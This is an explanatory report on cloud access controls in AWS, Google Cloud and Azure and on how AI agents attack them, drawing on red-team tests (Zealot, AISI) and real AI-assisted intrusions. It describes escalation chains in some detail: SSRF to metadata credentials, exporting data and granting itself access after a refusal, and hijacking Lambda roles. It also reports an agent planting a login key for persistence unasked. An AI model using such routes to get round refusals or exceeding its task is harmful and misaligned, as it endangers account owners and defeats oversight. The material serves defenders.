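# Which Cloud Security Controls Hold Against an AI Agent That Probes for Gaps

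## What are these controls, and when does one count as surviving?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computers, storage and databases over the internet. A customer keeps what it rents in an account, and security controls determine who can read, change or delete what is there. Preventive controls block an action, while detective controls record it or raise an alarm. Most of these controls were designed when the expected intruder was a person. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a repeated cycle of planning, acting and reading the result. It can send a cloud provider any request that a person can, so the same controls now have to work against both.

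### Calls and credentials

To start a server, copy a file or create a user in a cloud account, a person or a program sends a request to the provider's programming interface (API), and the provider carries it out or refuses. The web console and the command-line tool are two ways of sending the same requests, and AWS applies its policies to an action regardless of the method. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, each request includes the action, the resource, the principal (the identity making the request) and details such as the network address and the time. IAM (identity and access management) first authenticates the principal by checking a credential, then authorises the request by checking policies. A few services, including the storage service S3, accept certain requests from anonymous callers.

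Anyone with a valid credential can therefore act as the principal it belongs to. IAM cannot independently verify who or what holds the credential. Unless a policy checks the network address or a second sign-in factor, a request from a stranger's laptop gets the same result as one from the office.

An IAM user is a principal with a lasting credential (a password or an access key), while a role has no lasting credential. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a permitted principal that takes on a role receives temporary credentials and has the role's permissions instead of its own until it stops using the role. Users, programs, AWS services and people who sign in through an outside identity system can all take on roles. A role can also take on another role, which is called role chaining, and AWS limits each chained session to one hour. Temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours.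 Until they expire, they "work almost identically to long-term access key credentials", according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, so a thief who steals one has as much power as with a permanent key, but for less time. Software on a rented machine usually gets its temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address inside the machine, and every application running there can use them.

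### Policies that grant and policies that cap

A policy is a document that allows or denies listed actions on listed resources, sometimes under conditions. An identity-based policy is attached to a user or role and sets out what that principal may do. A resource-based policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and sets out who may do what to it. Every role has a resource-based policy called a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role. When the principal and the resource are in different accounts, the identity-based and resource-based policies must both allow the request. The standard advice for writing policies is least privilege, which means giving each principal only the permissions its task requires.

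Administrators who follow that advice still make mistakes, and AWS offers several kinds of policy that limit permissions without granting any. A service control policy (SCP) is set at the organisation level and limits what principals in the member accounts can do. It limits even an account administrator with full permissions and the root user, the identity that comes with each account and otherwise has full access to it. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists exceptions, such as the organisation's management account. A resource control policy (RCP) is also set at the organisation level, but it limits what anyone can do to the organisation's resources. The two differ most when the caller is an outsider. If the policy on one company's bucket admits users from another company, an SCP on the bucket owner's account doesn't affect those users, because they aren't principals in that account,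 but an RCP does. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* gives an example of this kind.

A permissions boundary caps what identity-based policies can grant to a single user or role. A session policy limits permissions for a single session. Whoever requests temporary credentials for a role can use one to narrow the role's permissions but not expand them.

Conditions can narrow any of these policies. A network condition makes a permission apply only to requests from specified addresses or a specified private network. AWS's agent security guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* also recommends conditions on region, resource tags and time of day. It describes these conditions as limiting the contexts in which a permission applies without changing the permission itself. The main detective control is CloudTrail, the AWS service that records calls made to an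 account, though it records some kinds of call only if the customer turns that on.

### How AWS decides a request

For every request AWS gathers the policies that apply and works through them. AWS (2025) gives the order for a request within one account:

1. AWS looks for an explicit deny in any of the applicable policies, of whatever type. One is enough to end the matter.
2. If RCPs apply, they must allow the action.
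3. If SCPs apply, they must allow it too.
4. AWS then reads the policy on the resource. Depending on whom it names, an allow here can settle the request at once.
5. Otherwise one of the principal's identity-based policies must allow the action.
6. If the principal has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow it.
7. If the session has a session policy, that must allow it as well.

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. The root user is exempt from this default, but any SCPs and RCPs above the account can still restrict it.

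Two features of this order matter for everything that follows. A deny beats any number of allows, so nobody can cancel a prohibition by piling permissions on top of it. And every ceiling only subtracts. The arithmetic is that of sets. Take a role whose identity-based policy allows four actions: reading a file, writing a file, deleting a file and creating a user. Its permissions boundary permits the three file actions. An SCP above the account permits everything except deleting files. Then:

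- A (the role's policy) = {read, write, delete, create user}
- B (the boundary) = {read, write, delete}
- S (the SCP) = everything except delete
- what the role can do = A ∩ B ∩ S = {read, write}

Two actions remain of the four. Creating a user fell to the boundary and deleting a file to the SCP.

If somebody, by mistake or under attack, attaches a full administrator policy to the role, A becomes the set of all actions, but the ceilings keep A ∩ B ∩ S at {read, write}. If the same person also removes the boundary, the role can do everything in the account except delete files. The boundary therefore has to be protected against removal and change, and AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example of how to do this. An administrator wants to let a colleague create users. She gives him a permissions policy with full control of IAM, but puts him under a boundary that lets him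 create users only if they have a boundary of their own. His boundary also explicitly denies him permission to change the boundary policies or remove any boundary, including his own.

Resource-based policies are a partial exception. Within one account, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as the union of identity-based and resource-based policies, so a principal can do what either one allows. Whether a boundary limits a resource-based grant depends on how the resource's policy names the principal. If it names a role, the boundary and any session policy still apply. If it names an IAM user or a particular session of a role, they block the grant only if they contain an explicit deny. In AWS's example, a user called Nikhil has a boundary with no entry for Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys. He can still read a stored secret if the policy on that secret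 grants him access by name. His boundary explicitly denies access to the bucket that holds the logs, so a similar grant on that bucket has no effect.

If Q is what the resource's policy grants to a user by name, then in the notation above the user can do ((A ∩ B) ∪ Q) ∩ S. The SCP still limits all of these permissions, but the boundary limits only those in A. The boundary's text doesn't show what Q grants, so an administrator who reads it as a complete list of what the user can do will be wrong.

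For most resources in the same account, an allow in either the principal's policy or the resource's policy is enough. For roles and encryption keys, however, the role's trust policy or the key's policy must allow the principal. AWS's *IAM policy types* (2022) describes this as an extra layer of protection, since the owner of the role or key has to decide explicitly who may use it.

### The counterparts in Google Cloud and Azure

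The other two large providers, Google Cloud and Azure, use the same components under different names. Google Cloud suggests picturing its evaluation as three stages, although it runs them at once. A principal access boundary policy can make the principal ineligible to reach the resource, a deny policy can withhold the permission, and finally an allow policy has to grant it. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, Azure checks deny assignments first and then adds up all the principal's roles. An Azure role is a collection of permissions that an administrator assigns to somebody, whereas an AWS role is an identity that somebody takes on.

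| Function | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for software | Role | Service account | Service principal or managed identity |
| Grant | Identity-based or resource-based policy | Allow policy | Role assignment |
| Outright refusal | Explicit deny in any policy | Deny policy | Deny assignment |
| Ceiling | SCP, RCP, permissions boundary, session policy | Principal access boundary policy | Azure Policy, in part |
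| Level above the account | AWS Organizations | Organisation and folders | Management groups |

The controls in the ceiling row match least closely. A principal access boundary limits which resources a principal can reach, while an AWS permissions boundary can also limit which actions the principal performs on them. Microsoft compares SCPs with Azure Policy, but that doesn't make them equivalent, so a finding about SCPs needs to be tested on Azure before it can be applied there.

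### What counts as surviving

A preventive control survives an agent if it blocks an action no matter how often or in what form the agent requests it, and if the agent cannot edit the control.

Repeating a request does not get an agent past IAM, because an identical request under identical policies and circumstances gets an identical answer. Changing the form of the request can work. Many agents reach cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. AWS runs MCP servers that mark every request they pass along, and an administrator can write a policy that denies deletion whenever the mark is present. An agent that also has a command line can send the same deletion directly, without the mark, and the policy does not apply. AWS calls this a scope boundary and correctly points out that the mark works as designed. But if the purpose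 was to stop the agent from deleting files, the control did not survive, because the agent could still delete them by another route. Leaving the delete permission out of the role blocks both routes.

A policy on one role covers only that role. If an agent assumes a second role and uses it to delete the file, the first role's policy has not failed. The fault lies with the second role's trust policy or permissions. By contrast, an SCP that denies deletion throughout the account has to hold under every role it applies to.

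Whether an agent can edit a control depends mostly on who owns the control. In AWS's example company, a central team owns the SCPs and the boundaries, while the application team creates its own roles through an automated deployment pipeline. The pipeline can create a role only with the central team's boundary attached. An agent with the pipeline's credential could therefore write a broad policy for a new role, but the boundary would still limit the role's permissions.

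A detective control has to pass a different test because it doesn't block actions. It survives if its record is complete, the agent cannot alter that record, and the record leads to a response in time. A perfect log that an analyst opens the next morning helps explain what happened, but it is read too late to protect anything.

An agent can get through because a control was missing or misconfigured, or because the control worked as designed but didn't cover the action. Nikhil's boundary is an example of the second: the administrator set it up correctly and AWS enforced it correctly, but the action was outside what a boundary covers. Giving a role every storage permission for convenience, or not attaching a boundary to an agent's role, is an example of the first, and AWS lists both among the common mistakes with agents. These mistakes can be fixed by setting up the same control properly, but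 a gap in what a control covers requires another kind of control.

The distinction also determines what we can conclude from an incident. If an intruder gets in through an overly permissive role and the victim had no SCPs, the incident is not evidence about whether SCPs work. But some misconfigurations should still count against a control, because a control that few organisations manage to set up correctly protects few of them, even if its logic is sound.

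### Two kinds of agent

An outside agent works for an intruder and holds a stolen credential. It starts with the permissions attached to that credential and typically connects from a network the organisation does not own. If the credential is temporary, the agent also has limited time before it expires. Limits on source network and session length therefore directly affect this kind of agent.

An organisation's own agent, by contrast, uses a credential the organisation gave it and often runs on the organisation's network, so a condition on where requests come from will usually let it pass. It can cause trouble without being malicious. AWS describes agents that mistake production data for temporary files, agents that reason their way to a wrong conclusion, and agents that follow instructions an outsider has planted in their input (prompt injection). An agent under prompt injection may be pursuing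 an outsider's aims, but it still has the organisation's credential and location, so it poses the same problem for the controls as the organisation's other agents. The case of most interest here is an agent that has a request refused during its task and looks for a way round the refusal.

Such an agent often starts with more permissions than it needs. Developers commonly run coding assistants under their own administrator credentials, and AWS observes that when people held such broad permissions, their judgement was the safeguard. An agent under the same role lacks that judgement. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user, which should have no more permissions than that user, from agents that act alone when triggered by a schedule or an alarm. It warns against letting an agent take on a user's role, because the agent then has all the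 user's permissions and it is no longer clear from the log which of them acted.

The organisation's own agent can also get past a control through the people who run it, a route that an outsider lacks. When a task stops with an access-denied error, someone widens the agent's permissions to get it moving without asking whether the agent should have been trying that action. AWS identifies this pattern as a source of steady privilege creep. The agent ends up with access that IAM had correctly denied, without having edited any permissions itself.

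### What an agent changes

The provider applies the same decision logic to a request whoever sends it. An explicit deny blocks a language model just as it blocks a person, no matter how many times the request is repeated. But an agent is better than most people at trying many different things, which matters where some of them would work.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much an agent gains by checking every route. Suppose there are 200 possible routes to a secret in an account, and configuration mistakes have left two of them open. A human intruder with time to check 20 at random will find an open one in about 19% of cases, because the chance of missing both is (180 × 179) / (200 × 199), or roughly 81%. An agent that checks all 200 will find both every time. If no route is open, the person and the agent both fail. The agent therefore has an advantage only where there are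 gaps, and an organisation that relied on its mistakes being few and hard to find has lost much of that protection.

A full search is plausible for an agent because each attempt takes only one more model step and one more call, and because the agent has broad knowledge of what to try. The list of things to try is long, since each AWS service defines its own actions and, by AWS's count, IAM supports over 40 for the user resource type alone. Few human specialists know the whole list, but a language model trained on public documentation has seen much of it and can look up the rest.

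Patience matters because policies change. A closed route may open days later, after a developer has given one of the organisation's own agents a new tool and the permissions that go with it. AWS notes that agents' permissions can drift much faster than the yearly reviews many organisations inherited from managing human users. An attacking agent can easily keep repeating the same checks after a person would have given up or moved on to an easier target.

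An agent's speed affects detective controls the most. According to AWS, an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds. A thorough search for gaps may well be noticeable, since refused calls can show up in CloudTrail as access-denied errors. But if nobody reads the alert for ten minutes, the agent has ten more minutes in the account, and a response quick enough to stop an intruder typing commands by hand may come after the agent has taken the data.

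## How well do agents attack cloud accounts in controlled tests?

In controlled tests on both Google Cloud and AWS, AI agents have reached data that their credentials did not entitle them to. In the Google Cloud test, researchers had planted the weaknesses. In the AWS test, agents attacked a research platform and found weaknesses that its own engineers had not known about, which makes the result stronger evidence. Most other tests of attacking agents cover company networks, websites or single machines, and nearly all of them measure the agent's skill more than the strength of any particular control.

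### Zealot and the planted weaknesses

In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, described Zealot, an attack system it had built to test how much of a cloud intrusion AI could carry out alone. Five months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a real espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

Zealot has a supervisor and three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. The supervisor records all findings and decides which specialist acts next. Each specialist receives only the instruction for its current job and reports back. Unit 42 found that without a supervisor, agents duplicated work or got in each other's way.

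Unit 42 tested Zealot in an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate weaknesses. Unit 42 told Zealot in one short prompt that it was running on a machine in Google Cloud and that its mission was to take sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and querying large tables. Zealot got the data without any instructions on how to do it.

Several settings failed to stop Zealot. Its network was connected to another, where a machine ran a web application with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make the application send requests for them. Zealot could use that flaw to reach the machine's metadata service and obtain the temporary credential of the machine's service account, the identity that Google Cloud gives to software. The service account also had more permissions than it needed.

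Google Cloud did refuse one important request, Zealot's attempt to read the production data, because the service account lacked permission. But the account could export the same data to new storage. It could not read that storage either, but it could change the permissions on it, so Zealot gave itself access to the copy. The refusal was correct but did not protect the data, because the account's other permissions together allowed the same access. An administrator who had checked only whether the account could read the production data would have found nothing wrong.

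In Unit 42's tests, the first service account that Zealot took over had limited permissions, so the supervisor sent the network agent back to look at a connected network. There the system obtained a second account with much broader permissions. According to Unit 42, a system that followed a fixed sequence of phases would have missed the second account.

Zealot sometimes needed human help. The network agent often spent a long time examining an address that a person could see at once was irrelevant, and in several cases an agent was stuck in a loop until someone stepped in. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* concluded that such attacks may still need some human oversight. Unit 42 writes that an agent can discover and chain misconfigurations in seconds, but it does not report how long a run took, how many runs it made, how many succeeded or which models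 it used. The test therefore shows that such an attack is possible with occasional help, but not how often it would succeed.

Without being asked, Zealot also planted a login key on a machine it had taken over, so that it could get back in. Unit 42 interprets this as a shift toward "emergent intelligence". But human intruders routinely leave themselves a way back in, and training data that covered public accounts of intrusions would include many examples.

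Unit 42's main advice to defenders is that breaking any single link in the chain stalls the whole operation. This holds only if the attacker has no other route. When Zealot was refused permission to read the production data directly, it took another route. Unit 42 inferred its advice from how the attack worked, and reports no run in which it fixed one weakness and sent Zealot in again.

How far the advice holds depends on how many routes an account has and what they share. In an invented example, a route to some data needs five weaknesses, each present half the time, independently of the others. The route is open with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the account has 40 such routes with no weakness in common, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (31/32)⁴⁰, or about 72%. Permanently closing one route lowers that to 71%. If all 40 routes instead pass through one setting, correcting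 it closes them all. Defenders therefore gain most by fixing links that many routes share, and an agent's ability to look for detours makes other repairs less useful.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used agents to attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on AWS. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. The copy held no real data, but its defences matched those of the live platform, and the weaknesses found in it applied to the live platform too. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's machine and wanted to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

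AISI tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported flaws. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports labelled serious, but engineers who knew the code found that many of the flaws were less serious than the agent claimed, or impossible to exploit in practice. Sorting the reports took so long that this method required the most human time overall. In the second, an agent worked alone in the staging environment. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

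The second and third methods both found a misconfiguration in the environment's isolation. An ordinary user could exploit it to reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. The attack needed five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage costs, and all model usage in the project cost less than £1,000.

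The methods probably differ because an agent that reads code has to guess whether a flaw matters, while an agent with a credential can try an action and see whether AWS allows it. AWS's clear yes or no makes deny rules dependable, but it also gives the agent quick and accurate feedback on everything that no rule denies.

This exercise is better evidence about cloud accounts than Zealot is, because AISI had built the platform to be used and defended. But it does not show whether most of the controls work. AISI described what broke only in general terms, and did not list the organisation-wide deny rules, boundaries or network conditions in force, or say which of them the agents ran into. A control missing from the published failures may have stopped an agent, or the agents may never have tried it.

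AISI reported that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

### A hardened company network

AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. An earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

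On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The Last Ones had a planted route for models to find, and Zero Energy has none. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months. AISI then tested three OpenAI models:

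| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

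The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in public use. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The setup error remained even though AISI and expert reviewers had spent months on a network meant to be hard to enter.

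Thesis9 adds that the range contained no cloud systems, so its results are limited evidence about cloud policies. On a company network, an intruder can often attack the machines that enforce the rules. If those machines run faulty software, a model capable of original security research may find the fault and take control of the machines and their rules. A cloud provider evaluates IAM policies on its own systems, outside the customer's account. An intruder in the account can send requests to those systems but normally cannot take them over. The skill that beat Zero Energy would therefore not by itself get a request past an explicit deny, because that would require a flaw in the provider's own service.

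Other parts of the result do apply to cloud accounts. Customers run their own software on rented machines, and a model that can break into a hardened company server can presumably break into a similar server in the cloud and use any credential it finds there. A flaw in one web application was enough for Zealot. Zero Energy also shows that a model can keep searching for many hours, recover from failures and combine many small findings, and a search for gaps in permissions requires the same abilities. At a median cost of $168, few attackers would have to give up for lack of money.

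### What researchers test agents on

Little of the academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks covers cloud permissions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers published up to June 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The survey opens with cloud services and with privilege escalation paths that appear only when many services trust one another, but none of the specialised attack systems it lists focuses on cloud permissions.

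Its overview table lists 13 of these systems, though the text counts 11. Five concern gaining full control of a single machine, usually one running Linux. Three attack web applications, and two concern Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers on a company network. The remaining three deal with remote login, Wi-Fi and small connected devices. One of the single-machine systems, ChainReactor, is a classical planning program rather than a language model. It found 16 attack chains on machines rented from AWS and another provider. But those chains gave control of the machine itself, and how much access to the cloud account this provides depends on the machine's role.

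The benchmarks in the survey are mostly collections of hacking-competition puzzles, known software flaws and simulated networks. They have shown repeatedly that finding a weakness is harder for a model than exploiting one. In one experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them. In CyberGym-E2E, a 2026 benchmark, agents completed 7.6% of tasks that ran from discovery to repair, against 82.3% when they only had to write the repair. Given the Astra results, such figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now, but the difference between finding and exploiting weaknesses still matters for cloud accounts. Unit 42 points out that a caller can use a cloud provider's interface to list resources and check its own permissions. Weaknesses are easier to find in an account that allows those queries.

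One recent set of scores does concern cloud identities, although it tests analysis and not attack. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) compares a product from the company Sola Security with two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on questions that a defender might ask about a cloud environment. Higher scores are better:

| Question | Sola Security | Claude Code | Codex |
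|---|---|---|---|
| Which roles can read my storage buckets? | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Which identities give the widest reach if compromised? | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| How could an attacker get to my most powerful roles? | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Which resources are reachable from another account? | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Who are my ten riskiest identities? | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The coding agents' low scores offer little reassurance, because an intruder needs only one role that can read a bucket, not the complete list a defender needs. The scores do suggest that a general agent left to itself will miss a lot. Its advantage over a person is therefore probably smaller than that of an agent that checked every possible route to a secret, which would find any open one. The Sola Security results suggest that a purpose-built tool can find much of what a general agent misses, and nothing prevents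 an attacker from building one.

### Testing a control instead of an agent

Most of the targets in this research were designed to be breakable, including the competition puzzles and Unit 42's sandbox. He et al. warn that competition puzzles tend to overstate real-world ability because they usually present a single, already identified target with no active defence. A study that compared the same agent on an old puzzle set and in live competitions also found 71 cases in which the agent retrieved a memorised solution from its training data. When the researchers excluded those cases, the average success rate fell by 29%.

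Zero Energy avoids the planted solution, but it also tests agents rather than controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its aim as finding out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. AISI kept the network the same and changed the model, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes reflects a difference between models. To measure a control, a tester has to keep the agent and the account the same and switch the control on and off. Neither Unit 42 nor AISI reports doing this in a cloud account.

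Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy does not isolate the effect of hardening. One network is weakly defended and the other is hardened, but they also differ in layout and in whether anyone deliberately built in an attack route, and AISI tested different models on them. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder but cannot quantify the difference.

Two benchmarks in He and colleagues' survey come closer to measuring how well specific defences hold, though both are outside the cloud. PACEbench, from 2025, includes tasks in which a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, stands between the agent and its target. Every agent scored zero on those tasks. ExploitGym, from 2026, tests whether models can exploit flaws in programs while standard memory protections are on. The best models still succeeded at a rate that He and colleagues call non-trivial. The PACEbench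 result predates the Astra models, so it does not show that the same firewalls would stop them.

A comparable test of cloud controls would run one agent many times against two copies of an account, identical except for one control, such as an SCP that forbids a certain action. A single request is enough to show whether the SCP blocks that action, since AWS returns the same result every time. Repeated runs would show whether the agent reaches its goal another way, as Zealot did. Many runs would be needed because an agent that failed all 12 of its runs could still have a true success rate as high as 22%. An agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

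The testers would also need to record every refused request, since an agent that spent the whole run on an irrelevant address would fail with or without the SCP. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, makes the related point that an agent's final success does not show whether it stayed within its permitted scope. It concludes that assessment methods have fallen behind what agents can do.

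## What did agent-assisted intrusions get past, and what turned them back?

Unlike controlled tests, reports of real intrusions involve working organisations with whatever defences they had at the time. In the published cases, intruders using AI mostly exploited weak settings that security specialists had warned about for years, such as keys left in public storage and permissions far wider than a job required. A few controls stopped them, sometimes in the middle of an otherwise successful attack.

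### Eight minutes to administrator

On 28 November 2025, an intruder stole a key to a company's AWS account and gained administrator rights within eight minutes. Brucato and Clark, whose team at the security company Sysdig observed the attack, describe it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026).

The company had left the key in a public storage bucket, next to reference data for its AI models. The key belonged to an IAM user, so it didn't expire. Brucato and Clark advise companies to use IAM roles instead, because roles provide temporary credentials.

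The user belonged to a group with read access across the account, which let the intruder list what the company kept in at least ten AWS services. A list of the account's users, roles and functions shows an intruder where to try next, but administrators often grant read access freely because reading changes nothing. Later, as administrator, the intruder also read the findings of IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that shows defenders which resources outsiders can reach and which permissions nobody uses.

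The decisive mistake was in how the company set up permissions for Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code called functions. Each function runs with the permissions of a role. One function's role had administrator rights, and the stolen user account could change the code of functions. Anyone who can rewrite a function can use its permissions, so the account effectively had administrator rights too. Researchers had documented this kind of escalation before the attack. The intruder needed three tries and lost very little time on the first, which targeted a user whose name suggested administrator rights but who had none.

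The company had also not turned on usage logging in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models. Customers have to enable this logging themselves. The intruder checked the setting, found it off and ran nine different models at the company's expense. CloudTrail still recorded calls to Bedrock, but in less detail.

AWS blamed misconfigured storage buckets, not its own infrastructure, according to SC Media. The intruder did get in through a bucket, but the stolen key would not have led to administrator rights by this route if either that function's role or the permission to change functions had been narrower.

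### What the account refused

Brucato and Clark also list attempts that failed:

| Attempt | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Taking on roles called "admin" and "Administrator" | Not reported |
| Taking on "sysadmin" and "netadmin" early in the attack | Not reported; both worked later |
| Taking on the default administrator role in the organisation's management account | That role exists only in member accounts |
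| Taking on roles in two accounts with made-up numbers | The accounts were not part of the organisation |
| Starting a very large machine for AI work, five times | AWS had none available |

Most of these failures had little to do with anyone's security work. The attempt on the management account failed because AWS does not create the default role there, and the attempts with made-up account numbers also failed. The shortage of large machines was luck, and the intruder started a smaller one instead at $32.77 an hour.

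The refusals for the "sysadmin" and "netadmin" roles are more informative because IAM later granted the intruder both roles. Brucato and Clark do not say what changed. By then the intruder probably had administrator rights, and an administrator can usually grant itself permission to assume a role or rewrite the role's trust policy. If that is what happened, IAM applied its policies correctly both times, and the refusals protected the roles only until the intruder gained a more powerful identity.

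The intruder used five IAM users and 14 sessions of six roles, for a total of 19 principals, or 11 identities if each role is counted once. The intruder issued new keys for four existing users, and the fifth user was a new administrator. Disabling only the stolen key would have left the intruder with many other ways to act.

The account belonged to an organisation, so service control policies could have limited it. Brucato and Clark recommend using these policies to restrict which AI models and machine types anyone can use, but they don't describe the intruder encountering any. The case is therefore evidence only about permissions inside an account.

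### Was it an agent?

Brucato and Clark conclude that the intruder used language models throughout, to survey the account, write code and decide what to do next. The intruder quickly produced code with very thorough error handling and explanatory comments in Serbian. One script pointed to a public Anthropic code repository that does not exist, and one role session was named "claude-session". The made-up account numbers were runs of ascending and descending digits, which Brucato and Clark compare to AI hallucinations.

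The missing repository is the strongest of this evidence, because a person who copied a working address would not have pointed to a repository that wasn't there. The account numbers are weaker evidence, because AWS's documentation uses the one with ascending digits as a placeholder, and a careless person could have pasted it in. Scripts prepared in advance would explain some of the speed.

Together, the clues make it very likely that a model wrote much of the code. They do not show whether a person or an agent chose each step, because a person who repeatedly asked a chatbot for code would leave much the same traces as an agent running alone.

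### What people did and what agents did

The division is clearer in a case that the Israeli security company Sygnia investigated, reported in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026). A lone attacker compromised an AWS environment within 72 hours to extort money. The attacker first got an access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application. AI-assisted workflows then simultaneously searched for stored secrets, created ways back in, copied databases, and disrupted services to show the victim what the attacker could do.

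Sygnia found gaps in how the victim managed secrets, identities, software deployment and cloud permissions. Some secrets were stored as plain text in storage buckets. Monitoring and incident preparation were also poor. According to ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026), an attack like this would usually take one person several weeks. ThaiCERT reports an extortion attempt, while OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says the extortion succeeded.

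Running the four jobs in parallel makes such an attack harder to contain. A defender who removes backdoors one at a time may be slower than the agents creating them. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* therefore recommends automated responses that revoke credentials, freeze deployment pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at once.

Unit 42 bases that advice on a ransomware attack that took less than ten hours. It thinks human operators would have needed about two weeks. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions. Specialised agents did the work, passed their findings to one another in text files and changed their plans as results came in. The company that was attacked kept its administrator credentials in a system meant for secrets, but its code contained passwords and tokens, and the tokens gave access to that system. At the attacker's request, an agent also wrote an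 80-page audit of the company's security, covering dozens of weaknesses it had exploited.

In the fastest of these campaigns, agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), citing Google's threat researchers, attributes the campaign to a financially motivated group that used an autonomous multi-agent framework. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) dates it to the second quarter of 2026 and adds that the attacker used an AI coding chatbot and routed the activity through a compromised cloud environment.

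The credentials belonged to many third parties. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called it a mass exploitation campaign, so the victims presumably shared some weakness that agents could look for in bulk. The campaign also went through a cloud environment. Sygnia's recommendations include letting cloud machines connect only to approved destinations, which would make a hijacked account much less useful as a base for attacking others. Hultquist expects criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", which is a reason to prefer controls that work without anyone having to respond.

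### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

The attackers in these cases had to assemble or at least direct a system of agents, but since the summer of 2026 attackers have been able to download one. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source program for automated penetration testing. Its operator states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that specialised agents carry out. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

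ARTEX contains no language model and connects to whichever one the operator chooses. Attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI says show no noticeable guardrails when the operator describes the work as penetration testing. Defenders therefore cannot count on a model's provider to block the work.

The developer published ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions (forks) and a commercial edition still circulate. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public internet at the time. These figures are a poor measure of attacks, because some of the systems may belong to legitimate testers and a scan cannot find installations behind firewalls.

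Google's descriptions of the trend changed quickly. In September, its threat researchers wrote that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simple prompts to agents. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, recalled that statement and already described highly automated intrusions using agent frameworks. By November, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a growing shift among attackers to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

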